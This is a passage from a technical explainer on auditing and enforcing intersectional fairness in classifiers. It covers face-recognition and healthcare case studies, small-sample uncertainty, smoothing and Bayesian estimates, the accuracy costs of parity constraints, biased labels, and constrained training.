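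The choice of threshold therefore matters. At 0.9, the Cognitec software produced no false positives for any group but missed 8% of the people it should have found. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Cognitec has released several versions since the one in the database and told Biometric Update that they are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

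With the Idemia software, the police would not face this trade-off on the test photographs, because it made no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3052 to 3981. Outside that range, Black women had the highest rates of both errors. Their false positive rate was 6.1 points higher than the sum of the gender and race effects would predict, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Their miss rate was 3.4 points higher, with a margin of nearly 6, so the misses are compatible with a simple sum of the two effects.

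### A healthcare classifier and six language models

Face recognition is unusual because researchers can photograph volunteers and know the right answer with certainty. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues worked with the records of 376,357 members of a healthcare organisation in Ireland. They trained a classifier to predict which members would give negative feedback about the service, and compared groups defined by race, gender and age with white men aged 65 and over. The table shows how far each group's selection rate and true positive rate fell below those of the white men before any correction, counting the favourable outcome as positive.

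| Group | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| White women, 65 and over | −1 point | −1 point |
| Black men, 65 and over | −2 | −3 |
| Black women, 65 and over | −19 | −18 |
| Latino men, 65 and over | −12 | −12 |
| Latina women, 65 and over | −17 | −16 |
| Asian men, 65 and over | −57 | −55 |
| White men, under 65 | −18 | −18 |
| White women, under 65 | −23 | −23 |
| All others | −48 | −47 |

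If the separate effects of race and gender were simply added together, older Black women would be 3 points behind in selection rate and 4 points behind in true positive rate, but they were actually 19 and 18 points behind. For older Latina women, the sum is 13 points on both measures, close to the actual gaps of 17 and 16. The worst-off named group is male. The data contained too few older Asian women to treat them as a separate group.

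The smallest group had more than 9,000 records, of which about 3,700 would have been in the test set, so sampling error cannot explain an excess of 14 to 16 points for Black women. The design might explain some of the excess, because Kennedy and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold separately for different groups, which can create disparities as well as remove them. The classifier was also weak, with an F1-score below 0.3 for every group.

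Language models are harder to audit this way because they can often decline to answer. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 multiple-choice questions about people who differed in race and gender, such as which of two people had stolen some merchandise. In half of the tests, the text did not contain the answer and the correct choice was "unknown". Llama 3 chose it only 24% of the time, while the other five models chose it at least 99% of the time. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy ranged from 74% for Llama 3 to 93% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 95% margins of error of 1 to 2 points.

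The models were more accurate on questions that combined race with social class when the right answer matched a stereotype. But on questions that combined race with gender, five of the six models were more accurate when the right answer contradicted a stereotype.

Boufaied and colleagues also applied two of the measures from the previous section to the answers. The size-weighted gap was close to zero for every model. But on race and gender, when the text contained the answer, ε was infinite for five models because at least one group never received the favourable answer. For Llama 3, ε was 2.37, a ratio of almost 11 to 1. The two measures differ partly because the size-weighted gap discounts small groups.

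Inconsistent answers are a further source of error. Across 20 identical runs, Llama 3 gave its most common answer to a question only 73% of the time on average, though the other models were much more consistent. An audit that asks an inconsistent model each question only once will partly measure its randomness.

### How large a gap appears by chance

An observed rate varies from sample to sample even if the classifier does not. If a group's true rate is p and the auditor tests n of its members, about 95% of samples give a rate within

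1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the truth. With p = 0.8, the margin is 11 points for 50 people and 2.5 points for 1,000.

The largest difference between groups is more misleading than any single group's rate. It can't be negative, so when the groups' true rates are identical, chance can only push it above zero. The table assumes four groups of equal size, each with a true rate of 80%, and uses the normal approximation.

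| People per group | 95% margin for one group | Average largest gap | Gap exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 11.6 points | 20.6 points |
| 100 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Even if a classifier has the same true error rate for all four groups, an audit of 50 people per group will show a gap of about 12 points on average. A measured gap of 15 points is therefore not good evidence that the classifier is fair or unfair.

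For true positive rates, n is the number of truly positive cases, which may be much smaller than the group. If a tenth of the 500 Black women in a test set would repay a loan, the auditor has 50 cases for measuring the equal opportunity gap. A group of 50 people with a base rate of 20% has only ten positive cases, and the margin of error grows to 25 points.

Testing whether a combined disadvantage exceeds the sum of the separate gender and race disadvantages takes even more data. This excess, called the interaction, is calculated from four estimated rates, so its margin of error is twice that of a single rate when the groups are the same size and have similar rates. The margin is 5 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group and 22 points with 50.

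Repeated tests of one person also provide less information than the same number of tests of different people. The National Physical Laboratory ran about ten searches for each person who had no match in the database, or nearly 600 for the 60 Black women. If these searches had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false positive rate would have been 1.2 points. The reported standard error is 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give, presumably because a woman whose face produced one false match was likely to produce others.

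An observed error rate of zero is uncertain too. If 60 people drawn at random from a group produce no errors, up to 5% of the group could still be prone to them, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty applies to the Idemia software's perfect scores for 60 Black women. The test photographs were also mostly good, whereas police pictures vary in quality, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for them.

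### Smoothing small counts

Foulds and colleagues keep ε finite by adding a small constant to the counts. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, write the smoothed rate with two constants, α for favourable decisions and β for unfavourable ones:

smoothed rate = (favourable decisions + α) / (group size + α + β)

The constants act like imaginary cases. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 white men and none of 10 Black women. With α = β = 1, the smoothed rate for Black women is 1/12, or 8.3%, and white men appear 6 times as likely to get a loan. With α = β = 0.1, the rate is 0.1/10.2, or 1%, and white men appear 51 times as likely. If the lender had considered 1,000 Black women and approved 100, the two settings would give 10.1% and 10.0%, so the choice of constants would hardly matter.

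Molina and Loiseau also point out a problem with groups missing from the sample. If the smoothing constants are equal, such a group gets a smoothed rate of 50%. That is rarely the highest or lowest rate, so the group usually has no effect on the score, even if the classifier treats it worst.

A single smoothed figure also conceals how uncertain it is. Morina and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimate with an interval around it, which an auditor can compute in three steps:

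1. For each group, describe the possible values of its true rate by a beta distribution with parameters α + favourable decisions and β + unfavourable decisions.
2. Draw one rate at random from each group's distribution, and compute ε from the highest and the lowest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The average is the estimate of ε, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

If 8 of 10 people in a group receive a favourable decision and α = β = 1, the distribution from the first step puts the true rate between 48% and 94% with 95% probability. A group that small will make the values of ε vary widely, and a single value of ε would not show that uncertainty.

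Morina and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known true ε of 2.94 and six groups, one of which made up only 5% of the cases. The Bayesian estimate had the smallest average squared error at every sample size. They also tested the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and computes ε for each. On small datasets, the bootstrap did slightly worse than plain smoothing because some of the new samples contained too few members of the small group, or none.

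An auditor cannot use the Bayesian interval to test whether there is any disparity at all. In every draw, some group has the highest rate and another the lowest, so ε is always above zero, and the interval will exclude zero even when the groups' true rates are identical.

The method also can't make estimates reliable when groups are nearly empty. When Morina and colleagues audited a classifier trained on the Adult data by gender, age and race, ε for false positive rates was about 8.1, which means a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1 between two groups' rates. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lower estimated rate must have been below 0.03%. The smallest racial groups in the training data have only a few hundred members, even before they are divided by gender and age. A sample that small can't establish such a low rate, so the estimate depends more on the smoothing than on the classifier's errors.

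Foulds and colleagues later proposed models that use data from larger groups to help produce estimates for smaller ones, so the estimate for Black women depends partly on the data for white women and Black men. This makes the estimates more stable, though Morina and colleagues find the models harder to tune and slower to compute. If the model treats gender and race effects as additive unless the data clearly show otherwise, it will also shrink the estimate of the extra disadvantage that the auditor is looking for.

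### Estimating intersectional unfairness from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau rely on the small groups as little as possible. Samples usually contain plenty of women and Black people, so the auditor can measure ε accurately for gender and for race, then infer what these values imply for the intersectional groups.

There is an exact answer under two conditions. Gender and race must be independent in the population, so that the share of women is the same in every racial group. They must also be independent among the people who receive each decision, so that the share of women is the same in every racial group among those selected, and again among those rejected. Bayes' rule then gives

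SR(Black women) = SR(women) × SR(Black people) / SR(everyone)

and likewise for the other groups. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates is therefore the gender ratio times the race ratio. Because ε is a logarithm, the gender and race terms add up for each decision, and the larger of the two sums is the intersectional ε.

In the four-group example from the background section, the selection rates are 45% for men, 25% for women, 40% for white people and 30% for non-white people. The formula predicts a ratio of (45/25) × (40/30) = 2.4, close to the true ratio of 50/20 = 2.5. But for the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, it predicts a ratio of 1 when the true ratio is infinite. Gender and race are independent in that population, but among the people accepted, every man is Black and every woman is white.

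For a yes-or-no decision, the two conditions cannot both hold exactly if the classifier has gaps by both gender and race. Suppose it selects 50% of everyone, 40% of women and 45% of Black people. The formula gives a selection rate of 0.40 × 0.45 / 0.50 = 36% for Black women. Applied to rejections, it gives a rejection rate of 0.60 × 0.55 / 0.50 = 66%, so the two rates add up to 102%. They add up to 100% only if women or Black people are selected at the average rate. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet the conditions, and they use the sum of the single-attribute terms as an approximation.

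They also prove a bound that holds without the conditions:

ε ≤ (sum of the single-attribute terms) + 2√2 × s / √δ

Here s measures how far the data are from meeting the conditions, and is zero when they hold. Suppose a decision is picked at random, then two people who received it, and we compare how often the classifier gives that decision to each person's group. The log of the ratio between the two rates exceeds the bound in at most a share δ of such comparisons. In the four-group example, the sum is 0.88 and s is only 0.027, but its multiplier is almost 9 when δ = 0.1, so the bound is 1.12. This guarantees a ratio of at most 3.1 in at least nine comparisons out of ten. In fact, no ratio in the example exceeds 2.5.

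Exempting a share δ can allow large disparities between groups. Suppose all four groups are the same size, and a classifier selects 99% of Black men and white women but 1% of white men and Black women. Almost everyone selected comes from the two favoured groups and almost everyone rejected from the other two, so two random people with the same decision come from groups with different selection rates only 2% of the time. With δ = 0.1, this classifier counts as perfectly fair, so a developer can't rely on this kind of guarantee to protect Black women.

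Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using eight protected attributes at a time and a classifier that predicted poverty. The bounds were loose. The approximation was reasonably close on average, and it stabilized much faster than the smoothed estimate as the sample grew to 2,000 records. At that size, the smoothed estimate barely changed from one set of attributes to another, although the true unfairness varied.

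They improve the approximation by merging attributes wherever every combined group has enough data. For gender and race alone, this usually means merging the two, which is the same as measuring the intersectional groups directly. The approximation is more useful when there are many attributes, or when gender and race are in separate tables that the auditor cannot link. In the second case, though, the auditor cannot check the conditions.

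### Who bears the uncertainty

No estimate removes the uncertainty about small groups, so an auditor has to decide what to conclude when the data are insufficient. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this is a moral decision as well as a statistical one. In a group of one person, measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and neither figure means much. Weighting groups by size relaxes the standard for small groups, but a group that is small in the dataset may be large in the population, because disadvantaged people tend to be underrepresented in data.

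Their minimum requirement, which they call "minimal justice," is that the standard for a disadvantaged group must not be lower than for anyone else. It does not require giving such groups extra weight. They also object to measures like Molina and Loiseau's, which are presented as measures of equality but allow severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.

To test whether every group reaches the minimum level of performance that they propose, the auditor computes an interval for each group,

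accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

and compares it with the minimum. An "optimist" presumes that the classifier is fair, and rejects it only if some group's whole interval lies below the minimum. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair, and accepts it only if every group's whole interval lies above. With a minimum of 70%:

| People in the group | Measured accuracy | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
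|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 42–78% | accepts | rejects |
| 100 | 75% | 68–82% | accepts | rejects |
| 1,000 | 75% | 73–77% | accepts | accepts |
| 1,000 | 66% | 64–68% | rejects | rejects |

An optimistic auditor accepts a classifier that was right for only 12 of 20 Black women, because the sample is too small to rule out a true accuracy of 70% for that group.

Official auditors can make the same presumption. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a Cognitec threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and at most 0.4% for every other group, and the laboratory judged these differences not significant. With the Idemia software at the lower threshold, the rate for Black women was nearly three times the rate for white women, and the differences among the six groups were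 again not significant. Testing fewer people would have made both systems more likely to pass. The laboratory recruited 401 people because a smaller number would have made real differences harder to detect.

An optimistic test therefore gives an organisation a reason not to collect data on a group that its classifier may be failing. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training classifiers on growing portions of standard fairness datasets. Scores on the optimistic test tended to rise with more data because the classifiers improved. That is reassuring for a developer who retrains, but an auditor who tests a finished classifier on more people does not improve it, so the incentive not to collect data remains.

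The pessimist's test is also flawed when the classifier is right for everyone in a group. The formula then gives an interval of zero width, so a single correct decision would prove 100% accuracy. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. Its lower end is 27% for one correct decision out of one and 79% for ten out of ten.

A pessimistic test can also keep a good classifier out of use just because a group is small, which may hurt members of that group if the classifier would have served them better than the existing process. Himmelreich and colleagues therefore let the choice of test depend on the risks of the application. For gender and race, the required sample sizes are often manageable. If the measured accuracy for Black women is 80%, a sample of 44 Black women is enough to establish that the classifier's accuracy for them is at least 70%, while establishing that it is at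 least 78% takes a sample of almost 1,100.

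## Estimating the accuracy cost before imposing constraints

Before training a constrained classifier, a developer can estimate how much the constraint will reduce accuracy. The groups' base rates give a first estimate, and an existing classifier's scores give a better one.

### A classifier that makes no mistakes

Suppose, in the earlier example with four groups of equal size, that a bank's classifier predicts every label correctly. If each group has 100 people, and 50 white men, 40 non-white men, 30 white women and 20 non-white women would repay a loan, the bank approves exactly those 140 people. As the background section noted, such a classifier satisfies equalized odds but not statistical parity. Imposing equalized odds therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but every decision the bank changes to achieve statistical parity is an error.

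The bank approves 90 of the 200 men and 50 of the 200 women. Rejecting one more man or approving one more woman narrows the difference by one, so parity by gender takes 40 changes. That is 10% of the 400 decisions, which lowers accuracy by 10 points. By race, the bank approves 80 white and 60 non-white people, so parity takes 20 changes and lowers accuracy by 5 points.

For parity across all four groups, the bank can approve 35 people from each. This takes 15 + 5 + 5 + 15 = 40 changes and also lowers accuracy by 10 points. The result satisfies parity by gender and by race as well. Parity by gender alone already needs 40 changes, so imposing both the gender and race constraints lowers accuracy by the same 10 points as imposing the gender constraint alone.

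Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if two groups have the same selection rate, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Each error moves a group's selection rate away from its base rate by at most one person, so the gap between the two rates cannot exceed the group's error rate. If the bank selects two groups with base rates of 45% and 25% at the same rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least 20 points. With equally large groups, no algorithm can get the overall error rate below half of that, or 10%. This bound applies to the total error, so a classifier that already makes mistakes may lose less than 10 points of accuracy.

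A tolerance lowers the cost. The table gives the smallest accuracy cost, in percentage points, for exact parity and for two looser standards.

| Constraint | Exact parity | Gap of at most 5 points | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Race | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gender and race | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| All four groups | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |

With exact parity, rejecting 40 men who would repay lowers accuracy as much as approving 40 women who would default, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to avoid levelling down. Under the four-fifths rule, levelling down lowers accuracy more than approving more women does. Approving 22 more women raises their selection rate to 36%, which is four fifths of the men's 45%, and lowers accuracy by 5.5 points. Rejecting men to reach the same ratio would lower their rate to about 31% and accuracy by almost 7 points.

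### Why the second constraint is free

The bank can choose many sets of 40 changes that achieve parity by gender, but their effects on parity by race differ greatly. The table shows how many of the 100 people in each group the bank approves.

| Changes | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Race gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
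| Reject 40 non-white men | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Approve 40 non-white women | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10, reversed | 30 |
| Approve 10 white and 30 non-white women | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Approve 35 from each group | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Every row after the first has a gender gap of zero and loses 10 points of accuracy, but the race gap ranges from 30 points in favour of white people to 10 points in favour of non-white people. A developer who imposes only the gender constraint leaves the size and direction of the race gap to the learning algorithm, while adding the race constraint selects a solution with no race gap.

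For a perfect classifier and four equal groups, requiring parity by both gender and race never lowers accuracy more than the stricter of the two requirements does alone. Both hold exactly when white men have the same selection rate as non-white women, and non-white men the same rate as white women. Let D be the difference in base rates between the first pair and E the difference between the second. Closing both gaps lowers accuracy by (|D| + |E|) / 4. Parity by gender alone reduces it by |D + E| / 4 and parity by race alone by |D − E| / 4, and the larger of these equals (|D| + |E|) / 4. Here D is 30 and E is 10, so accuracy falls by 10 points for gender alone, 5 for race alone and 10 for both.

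Requiring parity across all four groups can reduce accuracy more than requiring it for gender and race separately. Suppose the base rates are 50% for white men, 30% for non-white men, 30% for white women and 50% for non-white women. Men, women, white people and non-white people all have a rate of 40%, so the bank can satisfy both per-attribute constraints without losing accuracy. But to give all four groups the same rate, it must change 20 decisions in each of two groups, which reduces accuracy by 10 points. The intersectional constraint has no additional accuracy cost only if the range between the base rates of white men and non-white women overlaps the range between those of non-white men and white women. In the running example, the ranges are 20–50% and 30–40%, which overlap. In the second example, each range is a single value, 50% and 30%, and the additional accuracy cost is half the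 difference between them.

Unequal group sizes change the picture. Keep the base rates of the running example, but suppose that a fifth of 1,000 applicants are women and a fifth of each gender is non-white:

| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| Approved by the perfect classifier | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Cheapest parity by gender and race | 50% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
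| Cheapest parity across four groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Parity by gender now lowers accuracy by only 4 points, because the bank can approve 40 more women without changing its decisions on the 800 men. Parity by race lowers it by 2 points and both together by 4, so adding parity by race to parity by gender again loses no further accuracy. But the only solution with a 4-point loss approves 80% of non-white women, of whom 20% would repay, and the largest gap in approval rates between the four groups grows from 30 to 40 points. Parity across the four groups lowers accuracy by 6 points.

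Adding the second constraint can reduce accuracy when the groups are unequal. If the race gap were 20 points instead of 10, the same approach would fail because the bank would have to approve 110% of non-white women.

### When predictions are uncertain

Real classifiers give probabilities. Let p be the probability that an applicant would repay. The most accurate decision is to approve when p is above 50%, and reversing a decision changes the chance of being right from the larger of p and 1 − p to the smaller. The expected loss is

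|2p − 1|

This follows from the error-rate formula that *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses to find the most accurate fair classifier. At p = 0.6, reversing a decision adds 0.2 expected errors, so reversing 10% of all decisions at that probability raises the error rate by 2 percentage points. The increase is largest for a perfect classifier, because every p is 0 or 1 and each reversal adds a full error.

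When one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold moves away from 50%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) showed that changing a decision then increases the expected loss by the distance between its probability and the new threshold. If a default loses a bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold is an 80% chance of repayment, and changing decisions near 80% increases the expected loss least.

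To see what uncertainty does to the running example, suppose that each group of 100 contains ten people with p = 0.6 and ten with p = 0.4, and that the classifier is certain about the rest:

| | Certain to repay | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 | Certain to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Non-white men | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| White women | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Non-white women | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

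The base rates and selection rates are both still 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The classifier is expected to misclassify 32 of the 80 uncertain people, so its expected accuracy is 92%.

For parity by gender, the bank again needs to change 40 decisions. It can reject the 20 men with p = 0.6 and approve the 20 women with p = 0.4, which adds 40 × 0.2 = 8 errors and lowers accuracy by 2 points. No other way of reaching gender parity adds so few errors, and this one leaves the race gap at 10 points. Parity by race alone lowers accuracy by 1 point.

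Imposing both constraints lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the second constraint now reduces accuracy too. White men and non-white women must end up with the same rate, but they start 30 people apart. The bank can reclassify only 20 people in these two groups at an average of 0.2 errors each. The classifier is certain about the other ten it must reclassify, so each of them adds a full error, which makes 20 × 0.2 + 10 = 14 errors. Non-white men and white women start only ten people apart, so equalizing their rates adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 errors. The total is 16 errors in 400 decisions, or 4 points.

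Accuracy usually falls fastest as a gap approaches zero. Zeng and colleagues proved that, for measures such as the statistical parity gap, the accuracy loss is a convex function of the gap allowed, so each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the example, narrowing the largest gap between the four groups from 30 points to 10 lowers accuracy by 1 point. Narrowing it to 5 lowers accuracy by 2.5 points in total, and closing it lowers accuracy by 4. Allowing a small gap can therefore avoid much of the loss.

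Equal opportunity is no longer satisfied automatically, since the true positive rate is 92% for white men and 80% for non-white women. But it is much cheaper than statistical parity:

| Constraint | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 points | 0.44 points |
| Race | 1 | 0.22 |
| Gender and race | 4 | 0.44 |
| All four groups | 4 | 0.46 |

To bring the true positive rate of all four groups to 90%, the bank changes its decisions on about nine people, all uncertain cases.

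### The most accurate rule under several constraints

A developer does not have to search through every possible set of changes. Yang and colleagues derived the form of the most accurate classifier under several constraints in 2025. If the classifier may use gender and race, and each has its own statistical parity constraint, the rule is to approve an applicant when

p > 1/2 + s(gender) + s(race)

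Each s is a shift in the threshold, positive for a group that the unconstrained classifier selects too often and negative for one it selects too rarely. For each attribute, the shifts average zero when weighted by group size. In the example with uncertain predictions, the gender shift is 30 points up for men and down for women, and the race shift is 20 points up for white people and down for non-white people:

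| | Gender shift | Race shift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +30 | +20 | 100% |
| Non-white men | +30 | −20 | 60% |
| White women | −30 | +20 | 40% |
| Non-white women | −30 | −20 | 0% |

Many applicants in this example have scores exactly at a threshold, and the bank must approve some of them at random. When scores vary continuously, ties are rare and the rule is an ordinary cut-off for each group.

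Adding the race constraint does not reduce accuracy further if the gender shift alone can bring the race gap within its tolerance, because the race shift is then zero. With the perfect classifier, for example, the gender shift is 50 points and the race shift is zero. The thresholds are then 100% for men and 0% for women, and the bank removes the race gap by choosing which of the applicants tied at those thresholds to approve.

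Under an intersectional constraint, each of the four groups has its own threshold shift. Per-attribute constraints don't allow this, because the shifts for women and for non-white people together determine the threshold for non-white women. When the base rates are 50%, 30%, 30% and 50%, both per-attribute shifts are zero although the four groups differ. Adding attributes means estimating more shifts from smaller groups. This is one reason *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) constrains the single-attribute groups and only those subgroups with enough members.

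For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the probability instead of moving the threshold by a fixed amount. The bank approves an applicant when

p × (1 − k) > 1/2

where k is the sum of a gender term and a race term. An applicant with p = 0 can never pass this test, whatever the value of k. Statistical parity may force a bank to approve people who are certain to default, and equal opportunity never does, which is why it costs so much less in the example. Equalized odds adds a second set of terms for the false positive rate. For decisions with more than two outcomes, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives a similar rule, which corrects the score of each outcome and picks the highest.

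### Decisions that may not use gender or race

The law may forbid a classifier from using a protected attribute when it makes decisions, even if the developer can use the attribute in training. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) gives the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions as an example.

Yang and colleagues show that the most accurate rule then shifts each applicant's threshold by an average of the group shifts, weighted by the probability, given the applicant's other features, of belonging to each group. If the shift is 10 points up for men and 10 points down for women, an applicant who is 70% likely to be a man given their other features faces a threshold of 50 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 54%. When the classifier knows the group, each probability is 0 or 1 and the rule reduces to the earlier one, as *Surrogate Losses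 for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also notes.

Under this rule, oddly, a woman whose career resembles a typical man's faces a stricter threshold than other women, and a man whose career resembles a typical woman's faces a more lenient one than other men.

The loss of accuracy can also be much larger. For example, the perfect classifier's features might reveal who would repay but nothing else about gender. Of the 140 people who would repay, 90 are men. If the bank rejects some of the 140 without knowing their gender, it rejects men and women at the same rate on average, so the men's selection rate stays 1.8 times the women's until nobody is left. Approving people who would default has the same problem. Parity by gender then requires the bank to ignore the predictions altogether. The most accurate way to do that is to reject everyone, which raises the loss from 10 percentage points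 to 35.

Hou and Zhang found a similar contrast for equal opportunity. They study a multiplier that measures how strongly the constraint moves the decision boundary. When the classifier may use the attribute, the multiplier stays bounded however small the permitted gap is. When it may not, the multiplier for some populations grows in inverse proportion to the permitted gap, so any error in estimating the constraint reduces accuracy correspondingly more. This is a worst-case result, and a classifier whose features predict gender well will lose less accuracy.

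### Making the estimate from data

A developer with a scored dataset can estimate the cost in four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts p, and check on held-out data that its probabilities are right within each group. If the classifier may not use gender and race, fit a second model that predicts them from the other features.
2. Apply the unconstrained threshold and compute each group's rates.
3. Search for the smallest shifts that bring every gap within the tolerance.
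4. Add up |2p − 1| over all the decisions that changed, and divide by the number of people.

Menon and Williamson point out that developers can try a different trade-off between fairness and accuracy without retraining, because only the thresholds change. A developer can therefore compare fairness constraints on gender alone, race alone, both, and all four gender-race groups in one afternoon.

The check in the first step matters because the estimated accuracy loss depends directly on the predicted probabilities. If women with a score of 0.4 actually repay half the time, approving them loses no accuracy, but the formula counts 0.2 of an extra error for each. The estimate is also the minimum loss possible with the available features, and a real training method may lose more, as later experiments show.

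### When the labels are biased

All these calculations assume the recorded labels are correct. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that "accuracy" in this literature often means only agreement with the labels in the dataset. If the labels understate how many women are qualified, a constraint that raises women's selection rate may lower measured accuracy while making the decisions more accurate.

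In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) formalized this argument. They proved that ideal data distributions always exist on which a classifier can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate. The same classifier shows a trade-off when a developer measures its accuracy on the given, possibly biased, dataset.

Two experiments that compared biased labels with true or unbiased ones support the argument. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) used synthetic data in which the true label is a person's potential for a successful career and the recorded label is high university grades. A fair decision rule did worse than an unfair one on the recorded labels, but about equally well on the true ones. *ABCFair* (2024) trained classifiers on the biased labels in a school performance dataset that also has unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell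 on the biased test labels but rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so choosing a method by its measured loss of accuracy could mean choosing the wrong one.

The theorem shows only that suitable ideal distributions exist, and a developer still has to show that the real population resembles one. A gap in recorded repayment may reflect real differences in income. If it does, approving more people who will default has a real cost. Even when the labels are biased, the benefit of a fairness constraint depends on which applicants get different decisions.

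The running example makes this concrete. Suppose the records wrongly mark 20 women in each group of 100 as unqualified, so that the true rates for women are 50% and 40%, the same as for men. A classifier that reproduces the records is 100% accurate by its own labels but only 90% accurate in truth. It also satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels at no cost, while rejecting 40 of the 90 qualified women. The bank can now reach parity by gender in several ways:

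| Changes | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Approve the 40 women with wrong labels | 90% | 100% |
| Approve 40 rejected women at random | 90% | 85% |
| Reject 40 qualified men | 90% | 80% |

All three changes lower measured accuracy by 10 points, but one raises true accuracy by 10 points and the other two lower it by 5 and 10. *How to be fair?* (2024) accepts that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false where the data are biased, but adds that satisfying a fairness measure does not necessarily make a classifier fair, and that developers need to understand the bias first.

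Simulations show how much the kind of bias matters. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), imposing statistical parity lowered accuracy only slightly when historical bias affected one input feature, but considerably when it affected another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This greatly affected the group's true positive rate and harmed fairness more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

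Biased labels can distort both the measured accuracy and the measured gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied programs that outline objects in images, and corrupted the outlines used as labels. In one test, enlarging the outlines produced a measured gap of 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7, while shrinking them made the measured gap too small. On a dataset of faces, increasing the corruption lowered the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. A constraint that closes the measured gap could therefore widen the true gap.

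Obtaining better labels for a sample can settle the question in a particular case. In the running example, the bank could reassess a random sample of the 150 women whom the classifier rejects. If the records are right, none of the women sampled will turn out to be qualified, and if the records are biased as described, about 27% will. For a job, a second panel could reassess the applicants without seeing the first panel's decisions. For a loan, the bank would have to lend to some of the women it would otherwise reject and wait to see who repays.

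## Imposing both constraints during training

A developer who accepts the estimated loss of accuracy can build the constraints into training, so that the algorithm searches for an accurate classifier among those that are fair enough. Selection rates are hard to constrain this way because most training algorithms improve a classifier through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change the decision for anyone. The selection rates then stay the same, so they don't show which adjustments would narrow the gap.

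### The covariance method

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) replaced the selection rate with a quantity that changes with every adjustment to the classifier. Their method applies to classifiers that separate people with a boundary, such as logistic regression. The classifier multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results, giving θᵀx for weights θ and features x. This sum is positive for people on the approved side of the boundary and negative for those on the rejected side. Zafar and colleagues treat it as the person's signed distance to the boundary, so a borderline applicant has a distance near zero.

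Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let z̄ be the average of z. Training then solves this problem:

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c

L is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to the recorded labels. The expression between the two limits is the covariance between gender and distance over all N people in the training data. Race has its own pair of limits in the same problem.

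If a share q of the people are women, the covariance equals

q(1 − q) × (women's mean distance − men's mean distance)

The constraint therefore limits the difference between the groups' mean distances. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint differently, by replacing the jumps in the selection-rate gap with straight lines that bound it.

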